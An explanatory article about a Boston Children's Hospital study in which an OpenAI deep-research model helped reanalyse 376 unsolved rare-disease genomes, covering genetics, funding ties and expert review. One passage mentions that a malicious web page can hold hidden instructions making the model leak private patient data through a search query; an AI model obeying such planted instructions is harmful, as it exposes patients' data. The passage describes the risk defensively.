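# How Boston Children's Hospital Used an OpenAI Model to Help Diagnose 18 Unsolved Rare Disease Cases

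## Why do many children with rare diseases have no diagnosis even after their genome is sequenced?

On 18 June 2026, the journal *NEJM AI* published a study in which specialists at Boston Children's Hospital used an OpenAI language model (an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts) to re-examine 376 unsolved cases of suspected genetic disease. Eighteen of those cases ended in a confirmed diagnosis, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Experts had already reviewed the DNA data in all 376 cases, many of them several times, without finding the cause. This is common, as roughly half of people with rare diseases still have no genetic diagnosis after extensive testing and specialist review.

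The definition of a rare disease varies. In the United States, it is a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people. According to the Manton Center, the hospital's institute for rare-disease research, 30 million Americans have one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than one person in 2,000. It reports that over 7,000 such diseases affect over 300 million people worldwide, and that 70–80% of the diseases have a genetic cause. Some higher numbers count genes instead of diseases. In OpenAI's recorded panel discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), the Manton Center's director, Alan Beggs, said that between 8,000 and 9,000 genes have a known link to disease and that the number is rising.

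Estimates of the wait for a diagnosis also differ. The review by Nguyen and colleagues gives an average of four to eight years, while the host of the panel said six to seven. These averages presumably leave out people who never get a diagnosis, so they understate the burden. Stav Rones, a participant in the center's research who noticed his first symptoms as a teenager, told the panel that it took him three or four years to learn that his problem was neurological and at least five more to learn that it was genetic.

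### Genes, variants and inheritance

DNA is a long chain of chemical units called bases, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. It contains about 20,000 genes, which are stretches of DNA that carry instructions, mostly for making proteins. A person has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from the reference sequence, a standard human genome that laboratories use for comparison. Everyone has many variants, and most are harmless.

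Children inherit nearly all of their genetic variants. A few are de novo, meaning they are present in the child but in neither parent. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans* reports averages of 65 to 73 de novo variants per child in three groups of families, with one or two more for each extra year of the father's age. Nearly all are harmless, but one that damages an important gene can cause severe disease in a child whose parents are both healthy, if one damaged copy of the gene is enough to cause the disease.

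Other diseases are recessive, which means that both copies of the gene must be damaged. Here too the parents are usually healthy, because each has one working copy, but the child has inherited a damaged copy from both. In either case the parents' DNA helps, so laboratories often sequence a trio, meaning the child and both biological parents. Comparing their DNA shows which variants are new in the child. It also shows whether two variants in the same gene came from different parents, so that both copies are affected, or from the same parent, which leaves the child one working copy.

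Laboratories can read this DNA with exome sequencing, which covers only the protein-coding parts of the genes, or genome sequencing, which covers nearly everything. Exome sequencing costs less, but its coverage is uneven and it generally cannot detect variants outside the protein-coding parts. Genome sequencing produces many more variants to sort.

*Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Manton Center, a four-year-old boy with a muscle disease called nemaline myopathy. Earlier tests on the boy alone had found one variant in the gene *KLHL40*, which causes the disease only when both copies fail, so nobody treated it as the answer. Genome sequencing of the boy and both parents then found a second variant, just past the end of the gene's coding sequence, that the earlier tests had not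 reported. He had inherited it from his mother and the known one from his father. Tests on his muscle tissue settled the diagnosis. Only one of 863 RNA readings of the gene came from his mother's copy, which showed that it was almost silent, and the copy from his father carried the other variant.

### From 3 billion bases to a list a person can read

Beggs told the panel that his team reduces a genome's 3 billion bases to a table of perhaps 500,000 variants, one per row. The table's 20 to 30 columns hold facts about each variant, such as how common it is in the general population, which gene it might affect, and whether the effect is likely to be damaging. The analyst then removes the common variants, because a change that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare and serious disease. That leaves several thousand variants, up to 10,000, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes.

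That is still too many variants to study one at a time. Catherine Brownstein, scientific director of the center's gene discovery group, told the same OpenAI panel that she starts with the known disease genes, in case somebody missed something. She then looks at de novo variants, genes where the child has a damaged copy from each parent, and large deletions and duplications. When she finds an interesting variant, she checks databases to make sure it isn't common or harmless, then reads the literature on the gene. Sometimes she finds after several hours that the variant cannot be the cause, and moves on to the next.

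Stricter filters shorten the list. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes another program at Boston Children's, which keeps a variant only if it is rare, probably changes a protein, has not already been labeled benign, and follows a plausible pattern of inheritance. In 2,144 patients without a reported variant, 62,637 variants passed, or about 29 per patient, which is few enough for an analyst to review. But a strict filter also discards variants that cause disease in unusual ways. It would probably miss the silent *KLHL40* copy, because the mother's variant lies outside the protein-coding part of the gene.

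### One invented variant, from table to diagnosis

Suppose a three-year-old girl has seizures and delayed speech, and a laboratory has sequenced her genome and those of both her parents. One of her copies of a gene, here called gene Q, is missing two bases. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, so the loss shifts every group that follows. Geneticists call this a frameshift, and it usually means that the copy yields no working protein. The girl's table lists this variant as a frameshift in gene Q that is absent from the population databases and from both parents. It passes every filter described above, but so do other variants.

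The analyst now needs to know whether gene Q could explain this child's symptoms. Doctors describe the same sign in different words, which makes their notes hard for software to compare, so geneticists use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of coded terms for signs and symptoms. The girl's record gets the codes for seizures and delayed speech, and a program can compare them with the codes for the disease that gene Q causes, if anyone has described one. Assigning the codes well takes time, as Nguyen and colleagues note. At Boston Children's, software extracts them from doctors' notes every month, which also picks up symptoms that appear as a child grows.

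The next place to check is ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record the variants they have seen and how they classified each one. It holds more than 4 million distinct variants. Only one laboratory has submitted an entry for 78% of them, which suggests that most have turned up in only one person (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*). So the girl's exact variant is quite likely not there. An entry would help but wouldn't settle the question, because some classifications in disease databases are wrong.

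The judgement itself follows rules that two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), issued in 2015. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, set out five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. "Pathogenic" means disease-causing. Each piece of evidence has a weight, from supporting to very strong, and a table of combinations gives the class. For the girl's variant three pieces count:

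- A frameshift is very strong evidence, but only in a gene where loss of function is a known cause of disease.
- A de novo origin is strong evidence if tests confirm that both parents are the biological parents and the child's symptoms fit the gene's known disease.
- Absence from the population databases is moderate evidence.

How the variant comes out depends on what people know about gene Q and about the parents.

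| What is known | Evidence that counts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No disease yet linked to gene Q | Moderate | Uncertain significance |
| Loss of gene Q causes a disease that fits; only the girl sequenced | Very strong, moderate | Likely pathogenic |
| The same, with both parents sequenced and parentage confirmed | Very strong, strong, moderate | Pathogenic |

The girl's DNA is identical in all three rows.

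"Likely" in this scheme means more than 90% certain, a cut-off that Richards and colleagues call arbitrary. The uncertain class therefore covers variants with anywhere from a 10% to a 90% chance of causing disease. The 2015 group considered a points system but rejected it because points would imply more precision than the science supported. A revised standard, now in draft, uses points, partly to divide the uncertain class into low, middle and high.

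If a research team finds a pathogenic variant, a laboratory certified under CLIA, the US federal rules for testing used in patient care, has to confirm it before it counts as a diagnosis. The 2015 guideline strongly recommends using such a laboratory for clinical genetic testing because the analysis and interpretation have become so complex. It also warns against calling a variant pathogenic on weak evidence, since a doctor who reads that word on a report is very likely to change the patient's treatment or stop monitoring a relative who lacks the variant. The *NEJM AI* study counted a diagnosis only if the variant was in one of the top two classes and a CLIA-certified laboratory had confirmed it.

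### Why so many tests find nothing

The share of patients who remain undiagnosed depends on whom a laboratory tests and what it counts as a diagnosis. Rockowitz and colleagues put it at 55–67% for people with a presumed genetic condition who have had exome or genome sequencing. Brownstein and colleagues cite success rates of 25–58% for exome sequencing, which would leave 42–75% undiagnosed. Boston Children's had a lower success rate, about 22%. Of 6,045 patients with usable results from its commercial laboratory, 1,303 had a variant that explained their disease, 2,065 had an inconclusive result, and 2,677 had no reportable finding.

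Some of these patients may not have a single-gene disease, so there would be no one variant to find. Others have a variant that sequencing can easily miss, such as a long deletion or a repeated stretch, because standard machines read DNA in short fragments that software then pieces together. Young children can also be harder to diagnose because the features that would point to a particular gene may not have appeared by the time of the test.

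In many other cases, the answer is already in the data. The Manton Center reports on a study of 744 families, most of whom had already had exome sequencing without getting a diagnosis. Genome sequencing led to a diagnosis in 29% of the families, but when the researchers checked what each diagnosis had required, only 8% of the families had needed the genome. For the other 21%, a fresh analysis of the exome data or some additional software would have been enough. This is strong evidence that the difficulty is often in interpreting the data, though these were research families with experts working on their cases, and a busy clinic might find fewer diagnoses.

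### How an old result can change

If a laboratory tests the invented girl in 2021 and the first paper to link gene Q to seizures appears in 2024, her 2021 report will list the variant as uncertain or leave it out. Something similar happened to a 29-year-old man in the series by Brownstein and colleagues. He has severe developmental delay, does not speak, and has lost much of his sight and hearing. Exome sequencing of the man and his parents found nothing in 2017. Genome sequencing later pointed to a gene that proved a weak candidate. The team then reanalyzed the same genome data using newer knowledge and found a small insertion in *RNU4-2*, a gene that researchers had by then tied to intellectual disability. *RNU4-2* does not code for a protein. The software that the team used to rank genes against his symptoms could not have returned it in 2024, however well they described him, because the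 gene was missing from that year's list and appeared only in the 2025 version.

Researchers link new genes to disease much faster in some fields than in others. *Recommendations for the re-analysis of existing genomic data from patients with epilepsy* (Robertson, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one standard list of epilepsy genes gained 244 genes in two and a half years, against a median of 27 for similar lists. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data*, a study in Northern Ireland, found that the first round of analysis had missed diagnoses mostly because the evidence linking the gene to disease was then too weak for the gene to be on the laboratory's list. Patients diagnosed only in the second, broader round waited a median of nearly five years for their diagnosis.

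Laboratories also reclassify variants when more patients with the same variant are found or when experiments test its effect. Mighton and colleagues report that 75–95% of reclassified uncertain variants move towards benign. A patient waiting for news of an uncertain variant is therefore more likely to learn that it was not the cause than that it was, which is useful to know but means the search must start again.

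Sometimes the information needed for a diagnosis already exists but is stored in different places. The testing laboratory usually keeps the sequence data, while the patient's changing symptoms go into the hospital's records, and the databases use different identifiers, formats and vocabularies. When one former laboratory returned its stored exome and panel data to Boston Children's in 2018, the data included HPO terms, which are standard codes for a patient's symptoms, for only 42 of 576 patients.

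### Why few people get a second look

Reanalysis means examining stored sequence data again, with newer knowledge or tools, after an earlier analysis found no answer. It needs no new blood sample or sequencing. More than 40 studies since 2016 have found that it adds diagnoses, though the reported gains range from 2% to 31% of unsolved cases. Robertson and colleagues want it to be a routine part of testing for epilepsy patients with a suspected single-gene cause, repeated about every 12 months. For genetic disease in general, many services follow an informal interval of 24 to 36 months between analyses.

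Actual practice falls far short of this. Rockowitz and colleagues cite a survey of 28 laboratories, of which only one did any automated reanalysis and 86% reanalyzed only when a doctor asked. Fewer than 10% of eligible patients get reanalysis. Even at Boston Children's, a wealthy research hospital whose clinicians broadly agree that genomes should be reanalyzed, only 754 of the 4,975 patients with a note about reanalysis in their records had received it. White, non-Hispanic patients were more likely to have had one than patients of other recorded backgrounds (9% against 5%), roughly what one would expect when reanalysis depends on someone asking for it.

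Money is one reason unsolved cases are not reanalyzed, since American insurers do not uniformly pay for it. Laboratories also have no obligation to reanalyze a case unless asked, the doctor who ordered the test may have left, and the family may have moved. But the main obstacle is a shortage of expert time. A full reanalysis repeats much of the work that Brownstein described, on a case that someone competent has already failed to solve, and has a fair chance of finding nothing again. "The bottleneck is time," she told OpenAI. The Manton Center has enrolled about 5,000 families, of whom perhaps 2,000 still have no diagnosis. Beggs said that his team had last looked at many of the unsolved cases years ago, with what was known then, and had not had a chance to go back.

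## Who carried out the study, and who paid for it?

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and staff at OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for part of it. The abstract of their paper, *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*, also lists the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), a US government agency, as a funder. Researchers at the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research ("orphan" is an older word for rare) led the hospital's side of the work.

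### The Manton Center

Boston Children's Hospital and the Manton Foundation set up the Manton Center in 2008. The center says it was one of the first in the world to work only on rare diseases. Its members are clinicians and scientists from different parts of the hospital. Catherine Brownstein described how it operates in *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*, a January 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Donations fund the center. Doctors throughout the hospital refer patients whose disease looks genetic but whose tests found nothing, and patients can also refer themselves. The center then collects the medical records and any earlier genetic data, and a team with mixed expertise reexamines the case. Sometimes it orders new sequencing or a newer kind of test.

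The cases have become much harder over the years. When Catherine Brownstein arrived in 2011, sequencing one exome cost nearly $4,000, so doctors chose patients carefully, and some had freezers full of DNA they were storing until the technology was available. About 80% of those first patients got a diagnosis. By early 2025 the same test cost $160 and was available almost anywhere, and the center saw families only after a test had failed. Its success rate had fallen to about 10% because other clinics were solving the easy cases. These are round numbers from memory.

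Beggs told the OpenAI panel that the about 2,000 families still without a diagnosis represent 10 or 15 years of accumulated data. The study's 376 cases would make up less than a fifth of that backlog, even if they all came from it.

A diagnosis can help a family even years after a patient has died. Catherine Brownstein told the podcast about three siblings who had died of a muscle disease some 20 years earlier. The researchers tested their DNA until it ran out. Much later, a pilot grant let the team study RNA, the working copy that cells make of a gene. Some of the siblings' RNA was still in storage, and the team used it to find the cause. The surviving brothers and sisters were by then planning to have children, and they and their partners could be tested for the same faulty gene.

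Before they turned to language models, Catherine Brownstein and her colleagues sought outside help through a competition. Around 2014, they gave 23 teams around the world data from three undiagnosed families. Brownstein recalls that two of the families received a diagnosis, and that teams that mixed clinicians, genetic counselors and researchers did better than teams made up only of computing specialists.

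### The authors

The paper's first author, Aaron Jaech, works at OpenAI. So does Suyash Shringarpure, who also worked on the project. According to OpenAI, he is a machine learning researcher and statistical geneticist who previously worked on genetic risk prediction and drug targets at the consumer DNA-testing company 23andMe. OpenAI supplied the model, and its staff helped design the method.

On the hospital's side, Beggs has run his own research program since 1992, much of it on inherited muscle diseases. Catherine Brownstein has helped find genes behind several conditions, including intellectual disability and psychosis that begins very early in childhood. She has a PhD, is not a physician, and rarely meets the families whose genomes she studies. Another author, John Brownstein, is the hospital's chief innovation officer and a senior vice president. He often speaks publicly about the hospital's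 use of AI, and several news reports quote him.

OpenAI lists Harvard as a third institution alongside the hospital and the company, but at least two of the researchers with Harvard posts, Beggs and Catherine Brownstein, also work at Boston Children's. Beggs is the Sir Edwin and Lady Manton Professor of Pediatrics at Harvard Medical School, and Brownstein is an assistant professor there.

### From a product launch to a published paper

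OpenAI had been working with Catherine Brownstein and featuring her in its publicity well before the study. On 12 September 2024, the company introduced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Its launch material included *Catherine Brownstein* (2024), in which she said nobody could be an expert in all 20,000 genes but AI could keep track of them. That December, OpenAI named her among the first ten medical researchers to receive a free subscription to ChatGPT Pro, which then cost $200 a month.

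Her account of that period, on The Cognitive Revolution, is more modest than the publicity. She mostly used the models to summarize papers and sort candidate genes, and they helped her cut a list of 20 candidates to three in about an hour and a half. She was skeptical at first, wondering whether a tool that needed constant checking would save any time. She changed her mind but still checked everything. The models often got citations wrong, and she avoided their web search because there was so much rubbish online. The study later used o3 Deep Research, a model that does its own searching.

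She was already working on a larger project. She told the podcast that she had a grant from OpenAI to develop exploratory methods of analysis, and that she wanted to know how much faster AI could solve a case and how little data it would need.

On 4 March 2025, OpenAI announced a consortium in *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). It promised $50 million in research grants, computing time and access to its models for 15 members: 13 universities or university systems, the Boston Public Library and Boston Children's Hospital. In one of the projects described, Harvard and Boston Children's were working together to shorten the time that patients, especially those with rare diseases, wait for the right diagnosis.

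About a week later, The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that Catherine Brownstein had received one of the consortium's grants and was working with an OpenAI engineer. She told the paper that the work had produced "some potential diagnoses for a handful of individuals" whom nobody had been able to diagnose. Some of these may later have been ruled out, and others may be among the 18 diagnoses that the team published 15 months afterwards.

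### The money

NICHD is part of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, so public money supported the study alongside OpenAI's. The abstract does not show what each funder paid for. OpenAI writes only that it "helped support" the research, without giving an amount or naming a grant program. The NextGenAI grant is very probably at least part of that support, because it went to the same researcher for the same purpose at the right time. A later grant for the next stage of the work comes from the OpenAI Foundation, not the company.

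OpenAI committed $50 million to all 15 members of NextGenAI. *Harvard and Boston Children's use AI to revisit unsolved genetic cases* (Çelebi, 2026) and TechBriefly (2026) wrongly reported that the whole sum was for the hospital's AI work, which made the company's contribution look far larger than it was. An equal split would have given each member about $3.3 million, some of it as computing time and model access instead of cash. There is no reason to think that the split was equal, or that one project received a member's whole share. The Crimson reported that Harvard's funding was also meant for a data project at the law school, the university's data science program and other research at the medical school.

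John Brownstein told the newspaper it was great to see funding from "non-traditional players" at a time when federal research money was under pressure.

Boston Children's is also an OpenAI customer. OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026) is a customer story, a form of marketing that describes how a client has benefited from a company's product. The hospital runs a secure internal version of ChatGPT for its researchers, clinicians and administrators. More than a third of its employees use AI in their daily work, and its uses include handling incoming invoices and helping to schedule operations. OpenAI says AI has saved the hospital about 60,000 hours, worth more than $7 million in labor. The commercial relationship is older than NextGenAI, since Catherine Brownstein mentioned the internal ChatGPT in her January 2025 interview.

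John Brownstein co-wrote the study and is an executive at Boston Children's Hospital, which buys OpenAI's software. OpenAI also publishes his endorsement on its sales page for ChatGPT for Healthcare.

| Tie between OpenAI and the hospital's researchers | When it became public |
|---|---|
| Catherine Brownstein appears in the launch material for o1 | September 2024 |
| She receives a ChatGPT Pro grant | December 2024 |
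| The hospital is using an internal version of ChatGPT | January 2025 |
| The hospital joins NextGenAI, and she receives a grant | March 2025 |
| OpenAI publishes its customer story about the hospital | May 2026 |
| OpenAI staff and hospital staff publish the study together | June 2026 |

Arrangements like this are common when researchers test a company's product, and the company's engineers often know best how to make it work. But this one meant nearly everyone involved had something to gain from a good result.

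### The claim of more than 40 diagnoses

The customer story came out on 29 May 2026, 20 days before the paper. In it, OpenAI says the hospital's AI work had already led to more than 40 diagnoses "that were previously thought impossible", compared with 18 in the paper. OpenAI credits a system that the hospital calls a "co-pilot geneticist", which combines a patient's genetic data and symptoms with the medical literature. The method in the study also fits that description.

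Little else about the 40 is public. The story does not list the patients or their diseases, name the model, cite a paper, or explain what counted as a diagnosis. It also omits how many cases the hospital searched, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Forty diagnoses would be a yield of 10% from 400 cases, but 1% from 4,000. It is also unclear whether the 40 are conditions or diagnoses, because the summary at the top of the page refers to "rare conditions diagnosed" while the text below refers to diagnoses. Two children with the same disease would count as one condition but two diagnoses.

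The 40 most likely include the 18. The team must have had its 18 results by late May, three weeks before the paper was published, and the hospital had no obvious reason to leave them out of a running total. In that case, at least 22 came from outside the study. The team may have found them by running the method on more cases afterward, or other groups in the hospital may have found them. The larger count may also include findings that would not meet the study's standard for a diagnosis.

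If the total includes the 18 diagnoses, "previously thought impossible" is an exaggeration. According to OpenAI's own report on the study, someone outside the research team had already made seven of them, but those seven were missing from the records the team had reviewed.

Catherine Brownstein, Beggs and Shringarpure discussed 18 diagnoses on the OpenAI panel in July, two months after the customer story. Catherine Brownstein also described other promising findings, but these were possible new links between genes and symptoms that the team was still investigating, not confirmed diagnoses.

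News coverage has blurred the two figures, 18 and 40. Çelebi and TechBriefly both present the paper as part of the wider effort that produced the 40, and both quote John Brownstein's remark about giving diagnoses to families "once left without any answers". The remark comes from the May customer story, so it is about the hospital's AI program in general, not the paper's results. Adding the two figures to get 58 may well count some patients twice.

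## What did the model do in each case, and what did people do?

In each case, o3 Deep Research read a list of the patient's symptoms and variants, searched the medical literature, and wrote a report on which gene might explain the disease. Specialists prepared the data and instructions before the run, and afterwards checked the model's suggestions and arranged the tests. OpenAI says the model did not diagnose any patient or make any clinical decision.

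### The information the model received

For each case, the team put together a packet without the patient's name or other identifying details. According to OpenAI, each packet contained the patient's age and gender, HPO terms for the symptoms, and a filtered table of variants. Some packets also had a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis, which names the kind of illness but not its genetic cause.

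HPO terms can be specific. Beggs told the July panel, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), that foot drop, which comes from weak ankles, has a separate code from weakness. Good coding matters for any method that matches symptoms to genes. The review *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that precise, complete terms improve the ranking of variants.

It is less clear whether a longer list of HPO terms helps. In *Population-scale genomic medicine with the Hong Kong Genome Project*, 27.1% of patients with more than eight terms got a diagnosis, compared with 22.6% of those with fewer. Patients with many symptoms may simply be easier to diagnose. *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing*, a study of pediatric cases, found no significant difference between short and long lists. Most of its patients had more than ten terms, so perhaps extra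 terms add little once a list covers the main symptoms.

The variant table listed how rare each variant is, what it probably does to the protein, its class in ClinVar, and the quality of the signal in each family member with sequence data. Most packets covered the child and both biological parents. Relatives' data helped modestly in Hong Kong, where the diagnosis rate was 26.4% with a relative's sequence and 22.6% without.

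Signal quality depends partly on sequencing depth, which is the number of times the sequencing machine reads each position in the genome. If a child has a variant on one of her two copies of a gene, about half of her reads at that position should show it. With only a few reads, a machine error can look like a real variant. Sequencing can also miss a parent's variant, which makes an inherited variant look new in the child.

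Shringarpure told the panel that the team spent a lot of effort curating the symptoms and the variants, and that perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 variants were left after filtering. The model normally could not consider a variant that the filters had removed. Even so, most of the difficult work remained. *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* reports that undiagnosed patients often have dozens to hundreds of rare variants that look damaging, and that usually only one or two of them cause the disease.

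### The instructions, and the warnings added to them

The team sent each packet with a prompt, the written instructions for a language model. Shringarpure said he and his colleagues began by asking Beggs and Catherine Brownstein what problem to give the model, what kind of answer they wanted, and which mistakes a careful analyst avoids.

The researchers asked the model for the most plausible molecular explanation, meaning the gene and its variant or variants, and told it to show its work. They asked for a single-gene cause, but the model sometimes named two genes when two explained the symptoms better.

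*How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the model seemed to falter at first, when the team tried the method on patients whose diagnoses were already known. The OpenAI staff and the geneticists then looked together for patterns in the wrong answers and added a warning to the prompt for each kind of error. For example, Shringarpure told the OpenAI panel that the model should not trust a variant unless the sequencing depth is high, because it may be a false positive. He said human analysts make similar mistakes. The team moved on to unsolved cases only when the model was getting roughly 80–90% of the known ones right.

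The team used a model that was available to anyone and developed the prompt and the procedure around it. ABC News nonetheless called the model "newly developed" in its report by Anthony (2026), *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*. Using an existing model makes the method easier to copy than a specially trained system would be. It also means that much of the specialists' contribution is in the instructions, which run to a page or more and don't appear in the news coverage.

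### How o3 Deep Research finds and reads papers

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for many minutes and returns a report with citations. It runs on a version of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. *Deep research*, OpenAI's system card on how it built and tested the feature, describes training the model on browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run short programs for calculations. Some tasks had known answers that a computer could check.

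According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the trained model plans and follows a series of steps, changing course when it finds something unexpected or reaches a dead end. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, lists the basic actions as running a search, opening a page, and finding a passage within the page. The model repeats these as often as necessary, then writes its answer with citations in the text.

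The model's main advantage for a geneticist is that it can go through more search results than a person would. Catherine Brownstein told the panel that people get tired of going through results on PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, and feel they have done well to reach page four. In one case, she said, the model went to page 30 and found a relevant paper from around the year 2000. She thought that she or a motivated colleague could also have found it with unlimited time.

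The packet had to be complete because the model might start work without requesting missing information. In ChatGPT, deep research starts with questions for the user, and another model then rewrites the request in more detail. Developers who connect their own software to the model through OpenAI's programming interface get neither step, so the model starts with whatever they send. OpenAI calls the version in the study "a publicly available research version of ChatGPT", which doesn't make clear whether the team used ChatGPT itself or the programming interface.

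At launch, OpenAI warned that deep research sometimes invented facts or drew wrong conclusions, had trouble distinguishing authoritative sources from rumors, and often failed to convey its uncertainty. These are serious problems in genetics, where a single paper can determine whether a gene counts as a known cause of disease. People can catch such errors by checking the sources the model cites.

Web searching also creates a privacy risk. The OpenAI developer guide warns that a malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that make the model send private data to an outsider, for example inside a search query. Removing names from the packets limited the harm such a leak could do, but anyone with another sample of a person's DNA could still identify them from a long list of their rare variants. According to OpenAI, the study used no protected health information outside approved environments.

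Other researchers can no longer repeat the work with the same model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI shut off o3 Deep Research there on 23 July 2026, five weeks after the paper came out and a week before the panel, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol instead. A newer model may well do better, but the team wrote the warnings in its prompt to correct the old model's mistakes, so anyone who switches has to test the prompt again.

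### What an explanation adds to a ranking

Software that ranks genes against a patient's symptoms existed long before this study. *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis* (Segal, McEntagart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, SimulConsult, which calculates a score for each gene from the variant table and the patient's findings. A score helps an analyst decide quickly where to look first, but the score alone doesn't show why a gene ranked first, so she has to reconstruct the reasoning before she can judge it.

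The study's prompt instructed the model to give the reasoning behind its answers. OpenAI describes the model as an "explanation-first" layer on top of the usual genetic software. It had to connect the symptoms, inheritance pattern, variant evidence and literature in a justification that a reviewer could question. Shringarpure said the aim was to avoid a black box that only names a gene.

A reviewer can check an argument of this kind by confirming that the cited paper exists and describes this type of variant, that the child has the symptoms the paper reports, and that the variant came from the parent named in the report. One failed check may be enough to rule out a candidate. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the model actually arrived at its suggestion, because the evidence can be checked independently.

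The model's explanation is a safeguard only if reviewers check it, because a fluent argument can mislead. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that an AI's errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where there is little evidence. Her study suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows it is wrong.

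Beggs said the reports usually named two to six possible variants, and that sometimes none was right. Since the prompt asked for one cause, these were probably a leading candidate and some alternatives. The model also gave confidence scores, which reviewers used to find the most promising candidates. OpenAI notes that the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 80 did not mean an 80% chance of being right.

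### What the reviewers did, and what counted as a diagnosis

At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. The team classified the variants by the ACMG/AMP criteria, as a clinical laboratory would. Cases where the evidence looked good went on to further testing.

The study counted a finding as a diagnosis only when it met four conditions:

- Qualified experts had reviewed the evidence.
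- The variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP criteria.
- A CLIA-certified laboratory had confirmed it.
- The clinical team had returned the result to the family.

This definition is strict because it excludes correct answers still waiting for laboratory confirmation and variants of uncertain significance that later turn out to be the cause. But it doesn't require the diagnosis to be new, so it includes the seven that someone else had already made.

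### An invented case from start to finish

The following case, including its genes, papers and numbers, is invented. It continues the story of the girl with a damaged copy of gene Q. When a laboratory sequenced her and her parents in 2021, she was three and nobody had linked the gene to any disease. In 2024, a paper described 11 children with seizures who each had one damaged copy of the gene. The girl is now seven and has become unsteady on her feet.

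Her packet contains her age and gender, HPO terms for seizures, delayed speech and unsteady walking, and a table of 3,000 variants, three of which matter here. The table's last three columns show how many reads at each position contain the variant.

| Gene | Change | Frequency in the population | ClinVar class | Girl | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Frameshift (two bases missing) | Never seen | No entry | 19 of 40 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 41 |
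| R | One protein building block swapped | Never seen | Uncertain significance | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 36 |
| S | Frameshift | 1 person in 400 | Pathogenic | 21 of 43 | 18 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

Gene S has the most alarming label, but the model sets it aside after finding that the disease it causes is recessive. The girl inherited one damaged copy from her healthy mother, and the table shows no damage to the other.

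On the literature alone, gene R looks like a stronger candidate than gene Q, which has one recent paper. Dozens of papers link gene R to epilepsy, one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease, and many patients with the disease walk unsteadily. The variant in gene R also appears to be de novo.

Sequencing depth is low at the position in gene R, with only eight reads from the girl and four from her mother. If the mother had the variant on one copy, each of her reads would have about an even chance of showing it, so there is about a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would. The girl's variant could be inherited, or it could be an error. For gene Q, the mother has 38 reads, so the chance that none would show a variant she carried is practically zero.

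The model opens the 2024 paper, compares the 11 children with the girl, and names gene Q as the most plausible cause, with a confidence score of 80. It lists gene R as an alternative with a score of 45 and notes the low depth.

Two geneticists review the report. Both open the paper and confirm that it matches the model's description. One would call the gene Q variant pathogenic. The other isn't convinced that 11 children are enough to establish that losing a copy of gene Q causes disease. They look further and find a second paper, from an unrelated group, with six more families. The added families are enough to establish the link, and the DNA data also confirm that both parents are the biological parents, so the geneticists agree that the variant is pathogenic.

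They also ask a laboratory to retest the gene R position with a different method. The laboratory finds the variant in both the girl and her mother. Since the mother has never had a seizure, the variant is unlikely to explain a severe childhood disease.

A CLIA-certified laboratory then confirms the gene Q variant in a new blood sample, and the girl's doctor gives the family the result. She counts as diagnosed only after these steps. Without the paper on the six other families, the reviewers might have left the variant classified as uncertain, and she would have counted as unsolved in the study even though the model had named the right gene.

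### How much of the work needed an expert?

Anthony reports that researchers told ABC News the model helped them sift through a case's data in about six to ten minutes. This is probably the model's running time, since OpenAI said at launch that deep research takes 5 to 30 minutes. At that rate, running all 376 cases one after another would take between 38 and 63 hours. This is much faster than a geneticist, who can spend several hours on a single variant and then discard it, but the six to ten minutes don't include the work before and after the search.

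An editorial on the study in *NEJM AI* used the phrase "minimal expert input", while OpenAI describes the approach as expert-led. Each description fits some stages of the work better than others.

| Stage | Who did it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and correcting the prompt | Geneticists and OpenAI staff | Mostly once, before the unsolved cases |
| Preparing the packet | The study team, with filtering software | Every case |
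| Searching the literature and writing the report | The model | Every case |
| Reviewing the candidates | At least two team members | Every candidate |
| Further tests and CLIA confirmation | Laboratories | Promising candidates |
| Returning the result | The clinical team | Confirmed findings |

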